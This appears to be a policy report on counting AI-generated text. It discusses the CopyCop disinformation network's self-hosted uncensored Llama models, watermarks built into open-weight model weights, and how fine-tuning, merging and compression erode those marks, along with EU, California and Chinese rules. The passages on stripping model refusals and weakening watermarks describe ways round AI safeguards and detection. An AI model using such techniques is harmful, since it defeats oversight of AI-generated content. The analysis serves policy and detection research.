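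The evidence is circumstantial but comes from several sources. Some articles still contained the model's replies to its operators, including one that gave its knowledge cutoff as January 2023. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who very likely runs the sites, showed French television a script that used Ollama. He had also told a conference in Moscow about plans to train an uncensored Llama model on Russian state media.

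Cost does not seem to have been the main reason for the move. Dougan complained in January 2025 that existing models had a Western bias and were not good at amplifying Russian news. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia* states that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that supports the network, built a server for its AI tools because foreign web-hosting services would have blocked its activity. Russian military intelligence helped pay for the server and the apartment that housed it.

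A publisher blocked by a company is in much the same position as one that has used up a quota, so CopyCop is good evidence that displacement can happen. We can infer little from it about how often displacement would happen, because few content farms have funding from an intelligence agency.

Nobody has published a count of the articles CopyCop wrote with its own models. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets* gives the only monthly figure, over 19,000 articles a month in spring 2024. That figure predates the evidence of self-hosting. At 400 tokens per article, a single machine generating 20 tokens a second could write that many in less than five days. Longer articles would take more time, but the network's hardware probably did not limit its output.

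The move lowered the quality of the output. Recorded Future suggests that removing a model's safeguards can make it worse at following instructions, which would explain why the model's replies kept appearing in published articles. Readers may not have seen many of those articles, because the network's AI-generated content received little amplification on social media in 2024, according to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024). These leftover replies also helped researchers identify the models, so a more careful operation of the same size could have escaped notice.

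### Whether a partial count is enough

CopyCop is an extreme case, and most users will probably stay with their current providers. Taboga argues that people buy a complete service rather than a set of weights. Their chat history and connections to other software don't move easily to another provider, and many businesses need a supplier they can hold to a contract. The closed models of the four US companies handled nearly 40 times as many tokens in July 2026 as in January 2025, even as their share of OpenRouter's traffic fell. Open-weight models often depend on large companies too. When Kimi K3 came out, Moonshot AI had to pause new subscriptions because it could not meet demand.

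In the invented month, coverage rises to 90% if hosting companies also keep accounts. If the quota then moved all 8 million displaced texts to users' own machines, the accounts would still cover 28 million texts, or 70%. A count that misses local inference could therefore capture most AI-generated text, even if a quota displaced many texts.

However, a provider can keep most of its customers and still lose much of the text in its account. Suppose 1% of a provider's customers publish half of its public text. If only those customers leave, the provider keeps 99% of its customers, but its account loses half the text. Heavy publishers also have the most to gain from getting around a quota, because they can spread the cost of moving over many texts.

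For judging whether a quota works, steady coverage is more useful than high coverage. A regulator who knew that the closed providers' accounts always covered 70% of AI-generated texts could divide the number of texts in those accounts by 0.7 to get the right total. But if all the displaced texts moved to uncounted systems, coverage would drop to 50%. The regulator would then count 20 million texts, divide by 0.7, and get about 29 million, when the true total was still 40 million. To find the missing 11 million, the regulator would need to make a separate estimate of the total from samples of published text.

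## Building the watermark into the model's weights

People who run an open-weight model themselves can leave out a decoding-time watermark. They may do so unknowingly, because the programs ordinarily used to run these models don't add one. A developer could publish its own program with a watermark switched on, but that program would have to contain the secret key, and users could still run the model with a different program.

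To embed a watermark in a model's weights, the developer alters them before publication so that the model's probabilities favour certain words. Any software the user runs to sample from those probabilities then produces marked text. The developer keeps the key and runs the detector.

However, users can change the weights too. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) introduced the term durability for how well a watermark survives such changes. They consider it essential because people publish open-weight models largely so that others can adapt them. At the time, the model repository Hugging Face hosted almost 200,000 edited models, with more than 200 million downloads.

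### Marks in the text and marks in the model

Some watermarks in a model's weights never show up in its text and are meant to prove that someone has copied the model. *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one for models that run on small devices. The owner changes some rows of the table of numbers that represents the vocabulary, so that they and other parts of the model satisfy a secret set of equations. To test a suspect model, the owner puts its weights into the equations and checks whether the results are unusually close to zero. The owner can also trace a leak by giving each customer a copy with different secret equations. Guo and colleagues report that the watermark survives fine-tuning, pruning and compression.

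A mark of this kind can't help count texts, because the test requires the suspect model's weights and the model's text contains no signal. At most, an inspector could use it to identify whose model a server was running.

### Training and noise

One way to make the signal appear in the text is to teach it to the model. Chenchen Gu and colleagues proposed this method, called distillation, in 2024. A "teacher" model generates text with an ordinary decoding-time watermark, and a "student" model learns to imitate it. In the simpler version, the student trains on the teacher's finished texts. In the other, it learns to match the teacher's watermarked probabilities at every token, by minimising

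loss = Σ KL(w(p_teacher), p_student)

Here p is a model's next-token probabilities, and w is the change the watermark makes to them. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and the sum runs over the tokens in the training text. After training, the student favours the green tokens without special software, and the original watermark's detector works on its text.

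Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, object that distillation takes a lot of data and computing power, but this seems manageable for a company that trains its own models. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, distilled a green-list watermark into an 8-billion-parameter model in about four hours on four graphics processors. A model as large as Kimi K3 would need far more computing power.

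Other methods edit the weights directly. Miranda Christ and colleagues (2024) give every token a random bonus or penalty, which the model adds to the token's score each time it generates a token. With the settings that Gloaguen and colleagues tested, a typical bonus multiplies a token's odds by about 1.8. The detector adds up the bonuses and penalties of the tokens in a text, which should roughly cancel out if the text is unmarked. The watermark, which Christ and colleagues called "Unremovable", has two weaknesses. It favours the same tokens in every context, so an outsider who studies enough of the model's text can work out which ones. It also needs a component that the prominent open-weight models lack, and a user can easily disable that component if it is added.

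GaussMark, which Block and colleagues published in 2025, adds small, secret random numbers to some of the model's existing weights, such as one matrix in a single layer. The detector calculates how each of those weights would have to change to make a given text more probable. If the changes tend to point in the same direction as the secret numbers, the text probably came from the marked model. This takes more computation than counting green tokens, because the detector has to run the model on the text and trace the result back to the chosen weights.

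A fourth approach trains the model and its detector together through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for producing text that the detector recognises. Neither Gloaguen and colleagues nor Bakshi and colleagues could make it work well. In the OpenStamp experiments, the detector caught 25% of the texts when the model sampled normally. When the model always chose the most probable token, the detector caught 99%, but 58% of the three-token sequences in a text were repeats.

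### OpenStamp

OpenStamp changes only the model's final layer. Before it chooses a token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. The final layer is a matrix U with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and multiplying it by h gives every token a score. The developer adds an offset matrix ΔW to U before publishing the model, so the scores become

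(U + ΔW)h = Uh + ΔWh

The first term is the score that the original model would have given, and the second is the watermark. The offset matrix is the product of three smaller steps, ΔW = GSP, which act on the hidden state from right to left:

1. P rearranges the hidden state so that passages with similar meanings end up close together. Bakshi and colleagues trained this matrix on 1.5 million text samples, using a separate model of sentence meaning as a guide.
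2. S selects a green list. The researchers sorted the rearranged hidden states into 254 clusters and fitted S to indicate which cluster a new one belongs to.
3. G raises the scores of the tokens on the selected list. Each cluster has its own list, which the secret key determines and which contains a quarter of the vocabulary.

OpenStamp's list depends on meaning rather than on the last few tokens, so a paraphrase will often get the same list. The selection is imprecise because S usually produces a blend of several lists.

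In most of the experiments, G added 1 to the score of each green token. This multiplies a green token's odds relative to tokens off the list by e, or about 2.7. If the selection were perfect and the green tokens started with 25% of the probability, the watermark would raise their share to about 48%.

To test a text, the developer compares how probable its words are under the marked model and under the original. The score is a log-likelihood ratio, averaged over the T tokens of the text:

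LLR = (1/T) Σ log(p_marked / p_original)

In the idealised example, every green token adds about 0.64 to the sum and every other token subtracts about 0.36. Marked text would average +0.12 per token, and unmarked text from the original model would average −0.11. Over 200 tokens, chance moves these averages by only about 0.03, so their scores would rarely overlap. Real text is harder to classify because the model often has little choice of word. The detector doesn't need the user's prompt.

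Bakshi and colleagues tested OpenStamp on 200-token continuations of news articles by Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two models with about 7 billion parameters each. On Llama-2-7B, OpenStamp detected at least 99.9% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 1%. With a similar loss of text quality, the output-bias watermark reached about 87%, and GaussMark and the distilled green list reached 45–55%. After another language model paraphrased the texts, OpenStamp still detected 91% of those from Llama-2-7B and 79% of those from Mistral-7B. Among unparaphrased texts, computer code was the hardest to detect, with rates of 92% and 84% at a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%.

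The loss in quality varied. Perplexity measures how poorly a separate model predicts a text, so a higher value usually means less natural text. It rose by 15–21% on three of four further models and by 48% on the fourth and smallest, which has 1.7 billion parameters. Llama-2-7B's scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning did not change significantly.

Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that OpenStamp cannot be used on a model whose original weights are already public. Comparing the two versions would reveal the offset, and users could keep the unmarked one. If a regulator required OpenStamp tomorrow, it would therefore mark only future releases, not Llama 3, GLM-5.2 or any other model that people have already downloaded.

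The other limitation is that OpenStamp's false positive rate can vary with the source of the text. A p-value is the probability that an unmarked text would score at least as high as the one being tested. The ordinary green-list test has a p-value that holds for any source, because unmarked text contains a known share of green tokens on average. OpenStamp's score has no such p-value, because its typical value on unmarked text depends on who or what wrote the text. The researchers set their thresholds using human-written news, and those thresholds might wrongly flag more than 1% of forum posts or of another company's AI-generated text. A regulator would have to measure the false positive rate separately for each kind of text in the count.

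Counting would also take a lot of computation. Checking every public text from the invented month against one marked model would require running that model on 40 billion tokens. Only the developer could do this, unless it gave the regulator the original final layer.

### What compression, pruning and merging do to the mark

Gloaguen and colleagues ran the first systematic test of durability. They put each watermark into Llama-2-7B, altered the model in the ways that users commonly do, and had it continue 100 news articles by 200 tokens each. The false positive rate was 5%, which is lenient, and with 100 texts the detection rates can be off by up to about 10 percentage points. These are the results for three of the watermarks:

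| Change to the model | Distilled green list | Output-bias noise | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Pruning of half the weights | 98–100% | Not tested | 91–97% |
| Merging with the original, equal parts | 50% | 93% | 68% |
| Merging with the original, 70% original | 17% | 83% | 33% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 24% | 48% |
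| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 23% | 29% |

Compression, also called quantization, stores each weight with less precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Pruning sets some weights to zero. Both methods are meant to preserve the model's behaviour, and the watermark is part of that behaviour, so it survives. Bakshi and colleagues found that OpenStamp still detected every test text after compression to 4 or 8 bits. This helps in counting text from locally run models, because the exposed machines that SentinelLABS found usually ran 4-bit models.

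Merging combines the weights of two or more models, typically to join their skills without further training. More than 40,000 merged models are available on Hugging Face, according to Scharff and colleagues. The merge in the table combines the marked model with the unmarked original. This is a hard test because people usually merge models that descend from the same marked release. The output-bias watermark does well because merging only shrinks its bonuses and penalties, but the watermark remains easy to disable.

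Scharff and colleagues repeated the merging test on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at a stricter false positive rate of 1%. Merging the marked model in equal parts with the unmarked original cut GaussMark's detection rate from about 89% to 34%. The rates for two distilled watermarks that don't use green lists fell from 88–90% to 7% and 2%.

They also found a way to limit the loss. At every step of distillation, their method temporarily blends the student with the unmarked original in random proportions, then adjusts the student so that the blend also produces watermarked text. With this training, the same two watermarks kept detection rates of 87–88% after an equal merge. The training took six hours on eight graphics processors, three times as much computing as the standard method.

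The gains were smaller on Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba. There, the detection rate for a green-list watermark after an equal merge rose from 27% to 45%.

### Why fine-tuning is worse

Fine-tuning does the most damage. In the table, detection of the distilled green list drops from 99% to 35% after 500 training steps, or roughly 8 million tokens of ordinary web text. After 2,500 steps, or about 41 million tokens, detection is no higher than 29% for any of the three watermarks, compared with 5% for a detector that flags texts at random. The damage can be unintentional, because fine-tuning teaches the model to write like the new examples, which have no watermark.

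The damage depends on the kind of training. Many users choose a method called LoRA, which takes less computation. It leaves the original weights in place and trains a small addition to them. After 2,500 steps of LoRA, the distilled green list still had a detection rate of 52% when the training data was web text and 99% when it was mathematics problems.

Gloaguen and colleagues measured that last figure on news articles, but when they fully fine-tuned the models on mathematics and tested them on answers to mathematics problems, none of the watermarks was durable. People usually fine-tune a model for the kind of text they want from it. A content farm that trained a model on product reviews, for example, would use it to write product reviews, where the watermark would probably be weakest.

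OpenStamp shows the same pattern. Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned their marked models on a set of instructions and answers, as developers do to turn a plain text predictor into an assistant. The detection rate stayed at about 100% on news text, but on answers to instructions it was 70% for Llama-2-7B and 45% for Mistral-7B. This was also a fairly gentle test, because the training did not change the final layer, where OpenStamp's mark is.

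A harsher test included the final layer and used about 60 million tokens of web text. All the watermarks weakened, though OpenStamp was still easier to detect than the others. A developer can avoid part of the problem by adding the watermark after its own instruction training, but it cannot control what users do later.

The training that protects against merging does little against fine-tuning. Scharff and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of each marked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model, one on mathematics and one on German, and then merged the two copies in equal parts. Each cell below gives the detection rates for English, German and mathematical text, in that order:

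| State of the model | Standard green-list mark | Merge-resistant mark |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 99%, 99%, 96% | 98%, 99%, 96% |
| Fine-tuned on mathematics | 35%, 41%, 21% | 36%, 40%, 24% |
| Fine-tuned on German | 35%, 14%, 25% | 34%, 17%, 29% |
| The two fine-tuned copies merged | 35%, 22%, 8% | 47%, 70%, 53% |

Before merging, the two watermarks perform about equally badly. Merging the fine-tuned copies restores part of the resistant watermark, probably because the copies share it but have learned different things, so averaging them weakens what they learned more than it weakens the watermark. The watermark doesn't recover if a user fine-tunes a model without merging it.

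Training the watermark for longer helps it survive fine-tuning, up to a point. Gloaguen and colleagues compared distillation on about 40 million tokens with distillation on 9 billion, using GPT-2, a small model from 2019. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1% was 47% with the shorter distillation and 63% with the longer one. A further test suggested that the benefit levels off well before 9 billion tokens.

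CopyCop very likely used uncensored versions of Llama 3. Even if Meta had watermarked the model before releasing it, the fine-tuning that removed its refusals might have weakened the watermark, making the text harder to count. No study here measured the effect of that kind of fine-tuning, so the amount of weakening is uncertain.

### What EU law asks of model makers

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, but the duty applies to AI systems, and a set of weights is only one component of a system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain how the Commission wants authorities to make that distinction. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

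The Act exempts many free and open-source AI systems from its other rules, but not from Article 50, so a developer who publishes a complete open-source chatbot must still mark its output. A developer who publishes only the weights has no such duty, though the European Commission encourages makers of models and other components to build in marking where this is proportionate and feasible. For models that the Act classes as posing a systemic risk, marking may also form part of the developer's separate duty to reduce that risk.

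If a company modifies another provider's system, for instance by training it on new data, and puts it into service under its own name, it becomes the provider of a new system. The original provider remains responsible for the original system. This determines who would keep the account for an altered copy in a count by provider, at least when a company offers the copy openly. It would also create many small accounts.

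An organisation that builds a system for its own use can also be a provider. A content farm in the EU that built a text generator from downloaded weights would probably have to mark its output. It would have little reason to comply, and an inspector would have to find it before enforcing the rule.

The Act exempts people whose use of an AI system is purely personal from the duties of deployers, its term for those who use such a system. If a person downloads weights from one site and a program to run them from another, the Act may not have required either component to mark text. It is unclear whether anyone would then be responsible for marking it.

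The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* doesn't close this gap, because it only encourages marking at the model level and defines "encouraged" as "purely voluntary". Model developers may sign it to help the companies that build on their work, and a system's provider may rely on a mark that the model's developer added, but the provider remains responsible for the result. Since fine-tuning can erase most of a mark, a company that adapts a marked model would have to test it again or add its own decoding-time watermark.

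There is a good argument for making the duty compulsory. The developer is the last party to handle every copy of a model before it spreads, so one decision could mark text from thousands of machines that no regulator will ever find. Without such a duty, people can avoid a watermarked chatbot by running an open-weight model of nearly the same quality, as Gloaguen and colleagues warn. The European Commission partly agrees, saying that marking at the model level would help downstream companies comply.

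The main argument against requiring model makers to build in a watermark is the state of the technology. A compulsory mark would affect every user, but people who wanted to avoid it could use an older model or one from a developer outside the EU's reach. It would also make the marked models slightly worse. In tests by Scharff and colleagues, the standard green-list mark raised the perplexity of English text from 3.8 to 5.4 and lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.8% to 67.5%. The loss is small, but developers compete on such scores.

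The durability results support the second view if the aim is to catch people avoiding a quota. They are less decisive for counting text from people who use a downloaded model unmodified, because those people would leave the watermark intact.

### Adding marked releases to the invented month

Suppose half of the 4 million local texts in the invented month come from models that their developers marked before release. Suppose also that 40% of that half comes from unaltered copies, and that the detectors find 99% of it:

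4 million × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.99 ≈ 0.8 million

The watermark would therefore identify about a fifth of the local text. If the closed providers and hosting companies already kept complete accounts, overall coverage would rise from 90% to 92%. Compressed copies can count as unaltered here because compression barely affects the mark. The assumption that half the text comes from marked models is generous, since models already public would remain in use for years.

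Altered copies produce 1.2 million of the texts from marked releases. If the detectors found 35% of those, as in the English tests after fine-tuning, the count would rise by about 0.4 million to a total of 1.2 million, or 30% of the local text.

False positives are a bigger problem than they were for the closed providers, because so little of the text is marked. The other 98 million texts of the month don't come from marked releases. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detectors would wrongly flag 980,000 of them, more than the 800,000 they correctly flag from unaltered copies. A rate of 0.1% would reduce the errors to 98,000. Bakshi and colleagues report detection rates of at least 99.5% at that false positive rate, on continuations of scientific papers and books. But if ten developers each released marked models with a separate detector, and the detectors rarely flagged the same text by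 mistake, the false flags would again approach 980,000.

A regulator could subtract the expected errors if it knew the false positive rate precisely, but it may not with a score like OpenStamp's. If the regulator assumed a rate of 1% and the true rate were 1.5%, the corrected count would still be too high by about 490,000 texts.

A quota would make the count less complete. Suppose it led people to generate 8 million texts on their own machines instead of through closed providers, and they all chose unmarked models. The detectors would still find 0.8 million texts from unaltered copies of marked models, but the local total would grow from 4 million to 12 million, so the share they found would fall from 20% to less than 7%.

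## Counting at model repositories and hosting companies

People usually get access to an open-weight model through a business other than its developer. A hosting company handles every token its customers receive, while a model repository, such as Hugging Face, distributes the model's files and handles none of the text the model generates. People often confuse the two, partly because some companies do both and partly because California law calls a repository a "hosting platform".

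### What hosting companies could report

A hosting company that bills by the token can report its volume as exactly as a closed provider can. In the invented month, if hosting companies reported their 8 million texts, coverage would rise from 70% to 90%.

A reporting rule would first have to specify which company reports. One request can pass through an application, a marketplace such as OpenRouter and a hosting company, and all three may record the same tokens. The simplest rule is that the company whose servers generate the text reports it. A regulator could then check that company's figures against the others' records. If a marketplace had bought 10 billion tokens from a host that reported only 6 billion, the regulator would know one of the figures was wrong.

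Many hosts promise not to keep records of their customers' prompts and responses. They can still keep a running total of the text they generate, since the total contains no text, but a regulator cannot match public texts with a host's logs. A host could instead add a watermark during decoding, since it controls the sampling software, but a competitor could then attract customers by offering unmarked text.

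More detailed reports pose a greater risk to customers' privacy. A monthly total for each model reveals almost nothing about any customer, but totals for each customer could reveal when a law firm was busy or which newsroom had begun to rely on AI. A quota on systems requires only the totals for each model, while a quota on account holders requires the totals for each customer.

### Small and foreign hosts

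Anyone who can rent servers can download an open-weight model and sell access to it. A regulator might exempt the smallest hosts to spare them paperwork, but heavy users could then move to those hosts. California faced a similar choice with its AI Transparency Act, which requires hidden labels in AI-generated images, video and audio. The Act at first covered only developers of systems with more than a million monthly users. An amendment, SB 1000, removed that threshold on 30 September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

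Foreign hosts are harder to deal with because customers can use them with only an internet connection and a way to pay. A regulator could require domestic marketplaces to report how many tokens they buy from each foreign host, but this would leave out tokens that customers buy directly from the host.

Suppose that foreign hosts outside the regulator's reach generate 2 million of the 8 million hosted texts and exempt small hosts generate another half a million. The table also shows what would happen if a quota then moved 8 million texts from closed providers to hosts that don't report:

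| Situation | Texts in accounts | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Every host reports | 36 million | 90% |
| Small and foreign hosts don't report | 33.5 million | 84% |
| The same, after the quota | 25.5 million | 64% |

The gap lowers coverage by only six percentage points at first, but by 26 points once people have a reason to use it. If every host reported, coverage would stay at 90% after the quota, because the hosts would report the displaced texts.

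### Rented processors and customer identification

When customers rent a bare processor and run the model themselves, the cloud company records only machine time, which is a poor substitute for a token count. At the speeds used earlier for local machines, 30 days of continuous work could produce between 213,000 and 6.5 million texts. Customers might also rent the processor to train a model, render a film or simulate proteins.

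To find out which, the cloud company would have to inspect the customer's work. Hospitals and banks rent servers on the understanding that nobody will look at their work. Some cloud companies also sell "confidential computing", in which the hardware encrypts data in memory so that even the server's owner can't read it.

Customer-identification rules could show who rents the processors. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report those who trained large AI models that could aid cyberattacks. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal in January 2025, and the department does not appear to have issued a final rule since. The proposed rule would not have required anyone to report how much text a customer generated, and it would not have covered American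 customers.

Identification matters more for a quota on account holders. Without it, someone limited to 1,000 texts a month could open ten accounts and generate 10,000. But checking identities would end anonymous use for people with good reasons to want it, such as dissidents or journalists working on a sensitive story. Small hosts would have to store copies of identity documents, which thieves could steal. These drawbacks are much greater than those of reporting a token total.

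### Why downloads don't measure text

A repository's records end when the files leave its servers. Hugging Face publishes a download count for each model, which rises when someone's software requests certain files. To turn that count into a volume of text, a regulator would need three quantities:

public texts = copies in use × texts generated per copy × share published

A download count is a rough guide to the first quantity and contains no information about the other two.

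Suppose a model has three users in a month. A software company's automated tests download a fresh copy of the model 200 times a day, which adds 6,000 downloads and no public text. A student downloads the model once and experiments with it for an evening. A content farm also downloads it once, installs it on a fast server and generates 6.5 million texts. The content farm accounts for about 0.02% of the repository's 6,002 recorded downloads.

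The count can also be too low. The content farm could copy the files it downloaded to a hundred other machines without contacting the repository again. The same models are also available from other sites, including ModelScope (a Chinese repository run by Alibaba) and Ollama's model library. Models also spread through file-sharing networks, as Meta's first Llama model did after it leaked in 2023. These errors don't cancel out predictably, which helps explain why Meta's models could lead DeepSeek's in downloads after losing their share of tokens.

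Download counts may still be useful as a warning. If a quota took effect in March and downloads of models suited to writing articles tripled in April, a regulator would have reason to look for displacement. The regulator would first need to exclude automated requests, since one company's new testing system could produce the same rise.

A repository could require people to identify themselves before downloading a model. This would give a regulator a list of names, but not the amount of text each person generates, which might range from nothing to millions of texts. The requirement would also burden open research, where students and independent researchers often compare dozens of models, and push privacy-conscious users towards mirrors that keep no list.

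### Tracing altered models

Repositories hold more information about where models come from than about how people use them. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and reconstructed family trees that connect each fine-tuned model to its parent. Some releases have many descendants, and the trees vary widely in size and structure, so an average number of descendants would be a poor estimate for any particular release.

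Counting by provider requires connecting each altered copy to the company or person responsible for it. The main record is the model card, a page of documentation that the uploader writes. Laufer and colleagues found that these cards tend to become shorter as models evolve, and that uploaders rely more on templates and automatically generated text. A template with a field for the parent model could still record descent more reliably than a long description that omits it, provided the uploader fills in the field truthfully.

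The researchers also found that licences drift along the family tree, from restrictive commercial licences towards permissive and "copyleft" ones. Copyleft licences let people reuse a work if they share their changes on the same terms. The researchers call this drift counter-intuitive, since one might expect a descendant to keep its parent's restrictions. If a developer's licence required users to keep a watermark or report their output, later copies might omit the requirement, even if it still applied in law.

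A repository could check some claims about descent by examining the models themselves. Laufer and colleagues found that members of the same family share more traits than unrelated models do, which could help identify an undeclared parent. The hidden equations that Guo and colleagues built into a model's weights would provide stronger evidence, and a repository already has the weights needed to test for them.

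### California's rule for repositories

From 1 January 2027, AB 853, a 2025 amendment to California's AI Transparency Act, will bar model repositories from "knowingly" offering a generative AI system that does not place disclosures "pursuant to Section 22757.3". AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), defines a "GenAI hosting platform" as a website or application that offers a system's source code or model weights for download, whether or not it charges for them.

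An earlier version of the bill covered any website that made a system available "for use", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025). That wording would probably have included hosting companies. Under the final definition, a company that runs models but offers no downloads has no duty as a hosting platform, but it may have duties as a developer.

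#### Whether the rule covers text

Section 22757.3 requires developers to put disclosures in images, video and audio. It does not list text, although the Act's definition of a generative AI system includes systems that produce text. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) concludes that the Act's requirements do not apply to AI-generated text.

The wording of the repository rule is somewhat ambiguous. Read very literally, it would bar repositories from offering any text-only model, because such a model places no disclosures under Section 22757.3. A more sensible reading is that the section requires nothing of a text-only model, so a repository can offer one without breaking the rule. Under that reading, the rule could affect a model that generates both text and images, but only because of the images. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

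The disclosure resembles the one in the proposed US AI Labeling Act, but it must also convey the developer's name and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link. An image file's metadata has room for all of this. In plain text, the identifier would need 26 bits to distinguish the 40 million AI-generated texts of the invented month, in addition to the 33 bits for the system and the time.

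California's law is unlikely to cover text soon. *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), a June 2026 analysis of SB 1000 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes progress on standards for watermarking images and video but finds it "far less clear" how to watermark text. The version of SB 1000 that became law three months later still covers only images, video and audio.

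#### What a repository has to know

The Act does not define "knowingly". Legislators added the word after the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed the bill in July 2025, as the version history in CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) shows. They also dropped a ban on tools designed mainly to remove disclosures.

Without the addition, a repository would have had to check every model or risk a penalty. The addition lets a repository that has never tested a model argue that it didn't know about the missing disclosure. A court might reject that argument if the repository had deliberately avoided finding out. A specific complaint about a model would also make it harder for the repository to claim ignorance, so the rule may lead repositories to remove models after complaints.

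The penalty is $5,000 per violation. For developers, large online platforms and makers of cameras and recorders, each day counts as a separate violation, but that clause does not mention repositories. The Act also leaves open whether a repository commits one violation per model or one per download. A repository offering 1,000 non-compliant models would owe $5 million if violations are counted by model, and possibly far more if they are counted by download.

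#### Amendments and lawsuits

SB 1000 seems to have widened the repository's duty indirectly. The bill as introduced did not list the repository section among those it would amend (BillTrack50, 2026), but it changed the section that the repository rule refers to. Because the disclosure duty now applies to developers of any size, a repository may have to consider image models from small developers, which the million-user threshold used to exclude. The other 2026 amendment, AB 2713, changed only the rules for large online platforms (final text in GovBuddy, *AB 2713*, 2026).

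SB 1000 also changed what a developer must do about altered copies. Morrison Foerster explains that a developer who knows that an "identifiable" licensee has disabled the disclosures has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. After a notice, the licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. The developer doesn't have to monitor or investigate licensees. Someone who downloads a model anonymously and alters it at home would probably not be identifiable, so the procedure has little effect on local inference.

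No one appears to have challenged the repository rule in court. xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued California in December 2025, but Mondaq's *California's GenAI Data Training Compliance Law AB 2013* describes that case as a challenge to a separate law on disclosing training data.

#### If the rule covered text

If California extended the rule to text and dropped the word "knowingly", repositories would have to test whether each model produced watermarked text. If a test took five minutes on one processor, checking all 1.86 million models in the Laufer study would take about 155,000 hours and cost $310,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The largest models would need more than one processor, but many of the others don't generate text and would need no test. A large repository could afford this if developers shared their detectors.

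Removing the models that failed would do more harm. Almost every text model released so far lacks a watermark in its weights, and fine-tuning can erase most of a watermark where there is one. Researchers need old models to repeat earlier experiments, and those who study watermarks need unmarked models for comparison. An exemption for research would preserve this work, but a repository would have to decide who counts as a researcher. The content farms could still use the copies they already had or download new ones from a mirror abroad.

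### China's checks by app stores

China requires app stores to make a similar check on finished applications. Under its *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, which took effect on 1 September 2025, a store reviewing an application must ask whether it generates content with AI and, if so, check the developer's materials on labelling.

Unlike California's disclosure rule, the Chinese measures cover text. They require visible labels in specified cases and hidden labels in a file's metadata. Copying plain text leaves the metadata behind, so hidden labels are of little use for counting articles or posts. The measures also forbid maliciously removing labels or supplying tools to do so, which resembles the ban that California dropped.

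These checks don't produce a count either, but they give the authorities a list of companies that could be required to keep one. A store could refuse an application if its developer had not reported how much text the application generates. It could also require applications that run a model on the user's phone to keep a running total and send it to the developer. This is one of the few ways to count text generated locally without finding each machine, and it could include people who aren't trying to avoid a quota but would never file a report themselves.

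It would also put a monitoring program on private devices. Sending only a total would reveal less than sending a log of the text, but users would have to trust that the program sent nothing else. People can install software on most computers without an app store, and a model's weights are data that another program reads, so someone who wanted to avoid the count could download the weights from a repository and run them with an open-source program.

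### Charging for equipment

If nobody can count the text that people generate on their own machines, a government could charge for the machines instead. There is a precedent in copyright law. Rights holders could not track who copied which song on home tape recorders, so Germany introduced a levy on recording equipment in 1965. Many European countries later adopted similar levies on recorders and blank media.

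The levies don't require any record of copying. The manufacturer or importer pays a fixed amount for each device or disc and usually passes the cost on to the buyer. A collecting society, which manages rights for artists and publishers, then distributes the money. EU law allows member states to permit private copying if rights holders receive fair compensation, usually through a levy.

Padawan, a Spanish company that sold blank discs and MP3 players, challenged how Spain applied its levy after a collecting society, SGAE, demanded about €16,800 for sales between 2002 and 2004. Padawan objected that the levy applied to all such products regardless of their use. In October 2010, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Padawan v SGAE* that a levy must be linked to presumed private copying. A state may presume without proof that individuals use the equipment to copy, but it may not charge indiscriminately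 for equipment that businesses and other professional users acquire for clearly different purposes.

The ruling interprets EU copyright law and would not directly govern a levy on AI-generated text, but the objection applies more strongly to such a levy. Blank discs are mainly for copying, whereas people buy graphics processors for many purposes, including games, design and scientific computing, and few use them to publish AI-generated text. The exemption for businesses would also work badly, since content farms are businesses and most private buyers publish nothing.

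US law shows how hard it is to define the equipment. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 put a royalty on digital audio recorders and their blank media but left out general-purpose computers. In 1999, a federal appeals court held that the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, was not covered either, partly because it copied music from a computer's hard drive. A levy on AI-generated text could not leave out computers, because they generate it.

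The amounts would be hard to set as well. The 4 million texts from local inference in the invented month contain 1.6 billion tokens. At 50 cents per million tokens, the upper limit of Mark Cuban's proposed tax, the total would be $800. Spread over 100,000 new graphics cards, that is less than a cent per card. A levy this small would be harmless, but it would hardly raise enough to cover its own administration.

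A higher levy would still do little to limit volume. If the levy were $50 a card, a student who used the card for games would pay $50 and publish nothing. A university with 1,000 cards would pay $50,000, even if its research had nothing to do with text. A content farm that generated 6.5 million texts a month with one card for three years would pay about 21 cents per million texts. Once the farm had bought the card, the levy would give it no reason to generate less.

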